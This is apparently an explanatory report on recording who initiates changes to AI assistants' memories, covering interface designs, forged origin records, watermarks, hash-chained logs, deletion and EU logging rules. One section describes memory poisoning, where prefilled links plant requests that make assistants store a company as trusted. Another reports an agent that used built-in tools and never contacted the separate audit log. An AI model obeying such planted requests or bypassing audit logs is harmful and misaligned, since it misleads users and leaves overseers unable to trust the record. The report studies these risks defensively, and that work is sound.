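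The study did not show the warnings to users, and its data suggest that users could receive a lot of them. The audit covered 22,971 messages from conversations in which ChatGPT had saved at least one memory. ChatGPT saved something after 2,050 of these messages, or 9%. In another 12,784 messages, GPT-4o found personal data to reword even though ChatGPT had saved nothing. A tool that offered a new wording every time would therefore interrupt more than half of the messages in these conversations, mostly over memories that ChatGPT never created. The shield predicts what a memory would contain much better than it predicts whether the assistant will save one.

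The nurse could ask "How do these two rental contracts for Berlin compare?" without mentioning that she is moving. She would probably get the same comparison, but she would lose any later help that relied on that memory, such as advice on registering her new address. That loss may be justified when the fact left out is a pregnancy or an illness, but most people would probably find it a nuisance to leave out the city they live in.

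### Four designs for the Berlin entry

None of these studies separately tested a label showing who initiated a change, but their results can still help compare four designs that a company could add to an ordinary memory page.

An *origin badge* is a short label beside an entry. If ChatGPT had labelled every entry in the accounts that Dash and colleagues studied, a typical list of 32 would have had about 31 labelled "saved automatically" and one labelled "you asked for this". Users would soon stop noticing the common label. It makes more sense to label only entries the user wrote or requested and entries that combine earlier ones, since these are unusual. The entry "Nurse in Berlin" could have the badge "combined from two memories", which opens the originals. The badge would not identify the mistake, but it would give the nurse a reason to open the entry, and she could then find the mistake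 by comparing it with the originals.

With *confirmation before saving*, the assistant would ask "Save 'lives in Berlin'?" while she was still discussing the contracts. She could change it to "is moving to Berlin", and the first error would never reach memory. In the audited conversations, the assistant would have asked such a question after about one message in eleven. Skipping the question for entries the user had requested would hardly help, because there were so few of them. Asking only about health, religion and other special categories would have reduced the number of questions per account from about 32 to about two, if the software could recognise those categories reliably.

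Confirmation works less well for the nightly job, which runs when nobody is there to answer, so its changes would have to wait. If the nurse ignored the questions for a month, her stored memory would be out of date.

A *notice with undo* lets the write go ahead and tells the user. In the chat, "Saved: lives in Berlin. Undo" is enough, because she knows she did not ask for it. After the merge, a notice in her next conversation would need more information, such as "Last night an update combined two memories", with both originals and an undo button that restores them. A notice requires no answer, so it interrupts her less than a question, but she may miss it. Users who learn to rely on notices may also assume that nothing has changed when there is no notice, as the participants who skipped unflagged entries in *Semantic Commit* suggest.

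A *filter by initiator* would let her list only the changes started by a particular party. Filtering for entries she never asked for would return almost her whole memory. Filtering for the few she did request would be more useful, because she could quickly check that they are still there in her wording. Combining the initiator with a date would also help. For example, "Changed by a background job since my last visit" would find the merge immediately, even in a long list. Users can ignore the filter until they need it, but for the same reason it helps only people who already suspect a problem.

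### How much interruption is worth it

In both controlled studies, people did more work to manage memory but did not report a heavier workload. MemoSync users inspected memory about eight to ten times as often as the other groups, but their workload ratings were equivalent within a medium-sized margin. Their task time did not differ detectably either, whereas people took 38% longer with *Semantic Commit* than with Canvas. One likely reason the work did not feel heavier is that the software showed people the relevant entries, so they did not have to search for them.

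These results probably overstate what ordinary users would tolerate. The participants were paid, and managing the list was either their task or closely tied to the code they were producing. The nurse, by contrast, opened the chat to choose a flat. A question about memory would interrupt her, and any benefit would come weeks later.

People's views also changed with experience. All 12 developers in the MemoSync interviews wanted an agent to ask before writing to memory. When nine developers used the finished system on their own projects for a week, several wanted fewer questions. One thought a plainly stated preference about naming variables should go straight into memory, and two did not want to confirm which memories were chosen for simple instructions. A participant in *Semantic Commit* likewise called the confirmations "overkill" when there were few conflicts.

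These users wanted the software to stop asking about things they had already made clear. To do that, the software must record who initiated each change, even if the user never sees the record. An application can then save a fact without asking when a user says "remember that I work in Potsdam", show a brief notice when the model saves her city unasked, and ask for confirmation only for sensitive facts and changes to text she wrote herself. In early trials of *Semantic Commit*, users said they trusted the AI less to make direct changes when they felt invested in the information, which supports asking before changing a user's own text.

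The memory page should open with a readable summary and keep each entry's origin one click away. The summary suits the many users who only want correct answers, and they can ignore the origins. The origins would matter most to someone like the nurse, who has found a false entry and needs to know whether correcting it is enough or whether an old chat, a second entry or tonight's job could bring the mistake back.

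## Forged, missing and deleted origin records

A page that shows the nurse where an entry came from is useful only if somebody recorded the origin and the record is accurate. A stranger may have written the request that appears under her name, an intruder may have changed the record later, or the company may never have kept a record.

### Requests the user did not write

Some web pages have a button that opens an AI assistant with a message already filled in, usually a request to summarise the page. Microsoft (2026) found companies adding a second request to these messages, asking the assistant to store the company as a source to trust or recommend in future. The assistant may keep this endorsement even though the user only wanted a summary. Security researchers call this technique *memory poisoning*.

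Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses promoting themselves. Tools for building such buttons are freely available. Microsoft counted attempts and does not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the entry. It found that success varied between assistants and over time.

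Even a log with all the fields proposed earlier would misclassify a successful attempt as the user's request, because the trigger is a chat message that contains an explicit request and arrives through the user's own logged-in connection. The audits of donated ChatGPT histories would probably have counted the resulting entry among the 4% that users requested.

The user asked only for a summary, so it would be wrong to call the write user-triggered. It isn't model-initiated either, because the model followed an instruction. *FORGETMENOT* divides storage into what users ask for and what agents save automatically, and the planted entry doesn't fit that division either. Such schemes cover only writes started by a legitimate participant in the conversation, so a log needs another value, "outside party", for commands written by someone else.

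It also needs to record how the text got into the message box. The application can detect when a link filled the box and could then ask the user to confirm any memory write the message requests. Pasted text is harder to handle because people paste their own notes as well as prompts they found on a website.

Microsoft advises users to check where a link leads, review the assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't remember creating. Not remembering an entry would be a poor sign of tampering in ChatGPT accounts like the audited ones, where users had not asked for about 19 in 20 entries. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation, but the explanation is only the assistant's own account, so it helps mainly if it leads to a source the user can open.

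Microsoft gives security teams searches that find suspicious links in emails, Teams messages and click records. In its own products, it filters known attack patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content and lets users inspect what the assistant has stored. Some attacks previously reported against Copilot no longer worked when the researchers tried them. Separating instructions from outside content should work well for commands hidden in a document, because the application fetches the document itself and can mark it as outside content. The separation works less well for a prefilled message, unless the application treats that message as outside content too.

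### An origin field inside the memory it describes

An intruder who can edit the memory store directly can add an entry and set its origin to "user". In *MEMMARK*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) call this a circular failure because the disputed memory and the fields used to verify it are in the same store, so anyone who can rewrite one can rewrite the other. They consider an investigator who has only a copy of the memory, because the logs are lost or the attacker controls them.

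A digital signature offers some protection. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a study of open agent systems, sketches an entry that the memory service signs, with a hash of the text and a chain of references back to what the user wanted. An intruder who lacks the service's key could not change the text or the origin without invalidating the signature. *MutMem* (2026), which describes a system that signs changes to an agent's memory, acknowledges that the technique is well established. But an intruder who takes over the signing service can sign a false origin, and signatures on separate entries don't reveal that somebody has deleted one.

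### A watermark in the choice of words

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that someone with the right key can detect. MemMark, a system built by Zhang, Mao and colleagues, hides one in choices that make little difference to the memory. Before a write, it prompts the model for several acceptable versions, four by default, and a weight for each that reflects the model's preference. The versions may differ in wording, in which existing entry they update, or in which entry they link to. For the nurse, "lives in Berlin" and "resident of Berlin" would do equally well, so MemMark can use a secret key to choose between them.

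Suppose the model gives these two wordings weights of 0.7 and 0.3. MemMark arranges 100 positions in a circle and assigns 70 to the first wording and 30 to the second. The hidden message determines a position *x*, and the key and the context of the write determine a shift *s*. MemMark stores the wording at position

(x + s) mod 100

*s* looks random to anyone without the key, so the first wording still comes up 70% of the time. An investigator with the key can recompute *s* and check whether the stored wording is the one it selects. A long run of matches is unlikely to be chance, though a single match proves little.

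The researchers tested MemMark on the ten LoCoMo conversations, using three models and two memory systems, A-MEM and Graphiti. They hid a 40-bit message and recovered all of it from the final memory. They report recovering about 15% with a wrong key, although their tampering results imply up to 35% for some combinations of model and memory system. They recovered 51% of the message from an outside log when half of the log survived, and 8% when a tenth survived.

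MemMark was also compared with signed records alone, from which none of the message was recovered. Those records had no hidden message in them, so this result isn't evidence that signatures fail.

The researchers then tampered with the records in nine ways, at three strengths. On A-MEM, the strongest edits to content reduced recovery to 47% on average, and for one model, one kind of edit made recovery no better than with a wrong key. A separate check usually failed on the altered record, so an investigator would still learn that something had changed. When the researchers removed records, they could recover the whole message from the rest, and the software reported the gap.

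These are recovery rates, not error rates for a yes-or-no decision. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often their check would accept a memory store that someone else wrote, and an investigator would need that figure before accusing anyone.

With the watermark, the average question-answering score fell only from 0.282 to 0.280. But this average combines a small rise with A-MEM and a fall of about 5% with Graphiti.

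Recovering the message "from the final memory" also requires the alternatives and the context for each choice, which MemMark stores beside the entry. An attacker who deletes this data removes the evidence needed to check the watermark.

A successful check identifies only the owner of the key, normally the company whose software wrote the memory. The watermark is the same whether the nurse asked for the entry, the model chose to save it or a scheduled job created it. A request planted through a link would also produce a valid watermark, because the company's own software writes the entry. The nurse's correction in settings would have no watermark because she chose the words herself, so a missing watermark doesn't prove forgery. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a successful check doesn't show that a memory is true or safe.

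### Hash chains and logs kept elsewhere

In a *hash chain*, each log entry includes a hash of the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. But an intruder who controls the whole log can recompute every later hash and make the chain consistent again.

To prevent this, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, publish a summary of the log where the intruder cannot change it. Their software combines the hashes of a batch of entries into one hash, *M*, and publishes

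Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

where *H* is the hash function, *t* is the number of the batch and ‖ joins two values. Each published value depends on the previous one, so removing an entire batch leaves a visible break.

In tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different people different histories, with no false alarms. Since any change to the text changes its hash in practice, this result mostly confirms that the software works as designed. Publishing a value on a public blockchain after every 100 events cost $2.30 for 100,000 events. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a blockchain only when the parties have no intermediary they both trust. For an assistant's memory, sending an outside auditor one hash a day would probably be enough.

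The chain protects only what the recorder receives, and ensuring that it receives everything is explicitly not one of the system's goals. No one can trust entries written after an intruder takes over the machine either, because the intruder can log false origins and the chain will protect them like any other entry.

Another safeguard, used in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), is to keep a hash-chained log on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, so a deceived agent cannot edit it. Someone with full control of that machine could still rewrite the log, and nobody would notice unless an outsider had a copy of the latest hash.

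An agent may also bypass the log. When Kodathala left two agent programs' built-in tools switched on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never contacted the separate machine. For memory, the recorder is therefore safest in the store itself, because every write has to pass through it. Anthropic's Managed Agents keeps its version history this way. Only redaction can change a version afterwards, though developers still have to trust Anthropic with the history.

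| Record | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Origin field in the memory | What the field contains now | Whether someone changed it |
| Signed entry | That someone with the key signed this text and origin | Whether other entries are missing |
| Watermark | That the stored choices fit a secret key | Who asked for the write |
| Hash chain with a published hash | That nobody changed the covered entries after publication | Whether the entries were complete and true |
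| Log the agent cannot reach | That the agent did not edit the log | Whether the log's operator did |

All five methods can preserve a statement that was false when it was first recorded. If the application logs a prefilled message as the nurse's request, a hash chain will preserve that error. For an ordinary assistant, recording how each message arrived would therefore help more than a blockchain. A watermark is a useful fallback when someone has copied or leaked a store without its logs.

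### Records that nobody made or kept

Anthropic's log for organisations omits members' edits to their own memories. If a memory disappears from an employee's account, an administrator can't tell from the log whether the employee deleted it, asked Claude to delete it, or left a computer unlocked and someone else deleted it. An empty log therefore doesn't prove that nothing changed, though Anthropic may have other internal records.

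OpenAI says it may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. It doesn't promise to keep any logs, and it doesn't say whether they record who made the deletion. If the nurse notices in November that an entry vanished in September, she probably can't find out why, even if OpenAI wants to help.

A missing record is easier to interpret if the company publishes what it logs and how long it keeps those logs. If it keeps every deletion record for 90 days, a missing record is suspicious 20 days after the deletion but normal after 120. Ouyang and Hou's log adds an explicit marker for each deletion, so a reader can tell a deleted entry from one that never existed.

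### Removing the text but keeping the change

Suppose the nurse deletes "is pregnant" because she doesn't want the company to have it. On Managed Agents, Anthropic would still keep the earlier versions for at least a set retention period, unless someone deleted the whole store. Keeping every version would defeat the purpose of her deletion. But if deleting an entry also erased its history, an intruder could plant an entry and then remove the evidence by deleting it, and the nurse could no longer show that the assistant had recorded her pregnancy without being asked.

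Redaction resolves much of the conflict between deleting content and keeping a record of who changed it. On Anthropic's platform, redacting a version removes its text, path, size and hash but keeps its ID, the time and type of change, and who made it. Someone reading the history could see that a session created an entry in March and a user deleted it in April, but not what the entry contained.

If only a memory's text were removed, its path and hash could still reveal what it said. The path might include the word "pregnancy", and memories are often so short that a reader could guess the text, compute its hash and compare it with the recorded one.

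Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. Kodathala clears the encrypted contents but keeps the row, so the chain still verifies. If the chain includes a hash of a short memory, though, someone could still guess the text and check the guess against the hash. A developer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it, and destroying that value along with the text.

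*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, notes that the pattern of deletions can itself leak information. If the nurse turns off the storage of sensitive topics and one entry disappears a second later, a reader can guess what kind of entry it was. Redacted records therefore need restricted access and an expiry date too.

Later summaries may also contain what the user deleted. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests what survives deletion. Removing a source record could leave traces in the records derived from it. When everything derived from it was removed as well, the test recovered nothing, but it had complete lineage, which real systems rarely have. A company that keeps no lineage for the sake of privacy will find it harder to delete data thoroughly. It would do better to keep lineage, use it to find and delete the derived entries, and then redact the history.

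The same benchmark includes a filter to stop deleted facts from returning. It stores a fingerprint of each deleted fact and checks new writes against it. It makes the fingerprint with a secret key so that outsiders can't test guesses about what was deleted. The filter could stop the nightly job from saving "lives in Berlin" again, but it looks for exact matches, so "resident of Berlin" might get through.

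An exchange can still influence an assistant's memory after its original record is gone. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) removed individual exchanges from a memory built into Google's Gemma 3 model. An attack could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never stored the exchange. Ramesh points out that an exchange may have affected other parts of the memory before it is deleted.

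### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime. The Act defines high-risk systems mainly by their use, and one listed use is assessing people's creditworthiness. The duty would therefore cover a bank's agent that assesses loan applicants, including one that keeps notes on them. It would not normally cover the nurse's chat about rental contracts, because having a memory does not by itself make an assistant high-risk.

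*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, doesn't mention memory, but it requires logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring by the organisation that uses it. If a stored note can change a credit decision, a change to that note seems relevant, and the bank's supplier would be wise to log it. But Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, concludes from a close reading that none of these purposes requires logs of a system's individual components. The supplier can largely choose how detailed the logs are.

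Article 12 does not require anyone to record who initiated a memory change. Its only list of minimum record contents applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. That list includes the identity of the people who verify a match, who may not be the people who started the identification.

Even identifying people can be difficult. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging in about 32 working hours and recorded use by organisation, not by individual. Recording each individual's use would have meant changing the company's login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with privacy.

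The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products. A European standard on logging could add detail before then. The draft was open for comment until 20 August 2026, but Mahale notes that the draft isn't public and that the Commission's request for the standard only refers back to Article 12.

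Some researchers think the Act already demands more. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of technical events are not enough when people and AI share the work, and proposes recording transfers of authority and who owned the final decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) relies more on Article 14, which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. It argues that a log can technically satisfy the recording duty but be too vague to support oversight. This is the stronger argument for recording initiators, since a supervisor at the bank can hardly oversee changes to an applicant's file without knowing whether a clerk or the model made them. But it is an interpretation, and Article 14 doesn't mention initiators either.

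According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), a voluntary security standard from OWASP, a software-security organisation, requires logs of an agent's security-critical proactive actions to include who approved them. The approver may not be the party that initiated the action.

The Act also requires suppliers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months, so a 30-day limit like OpenAI's would be too short for those logs. Except for biometric identification, though, Article 12 doesn't prescribe what a log must contain, so the bank could probably redact the text of an applicant's deleted note and keep the time, the kind of change and the initiator. Whether it could keep those details after a request for erasure also depends on EU data-protection law, which Mahale doesn't examine.
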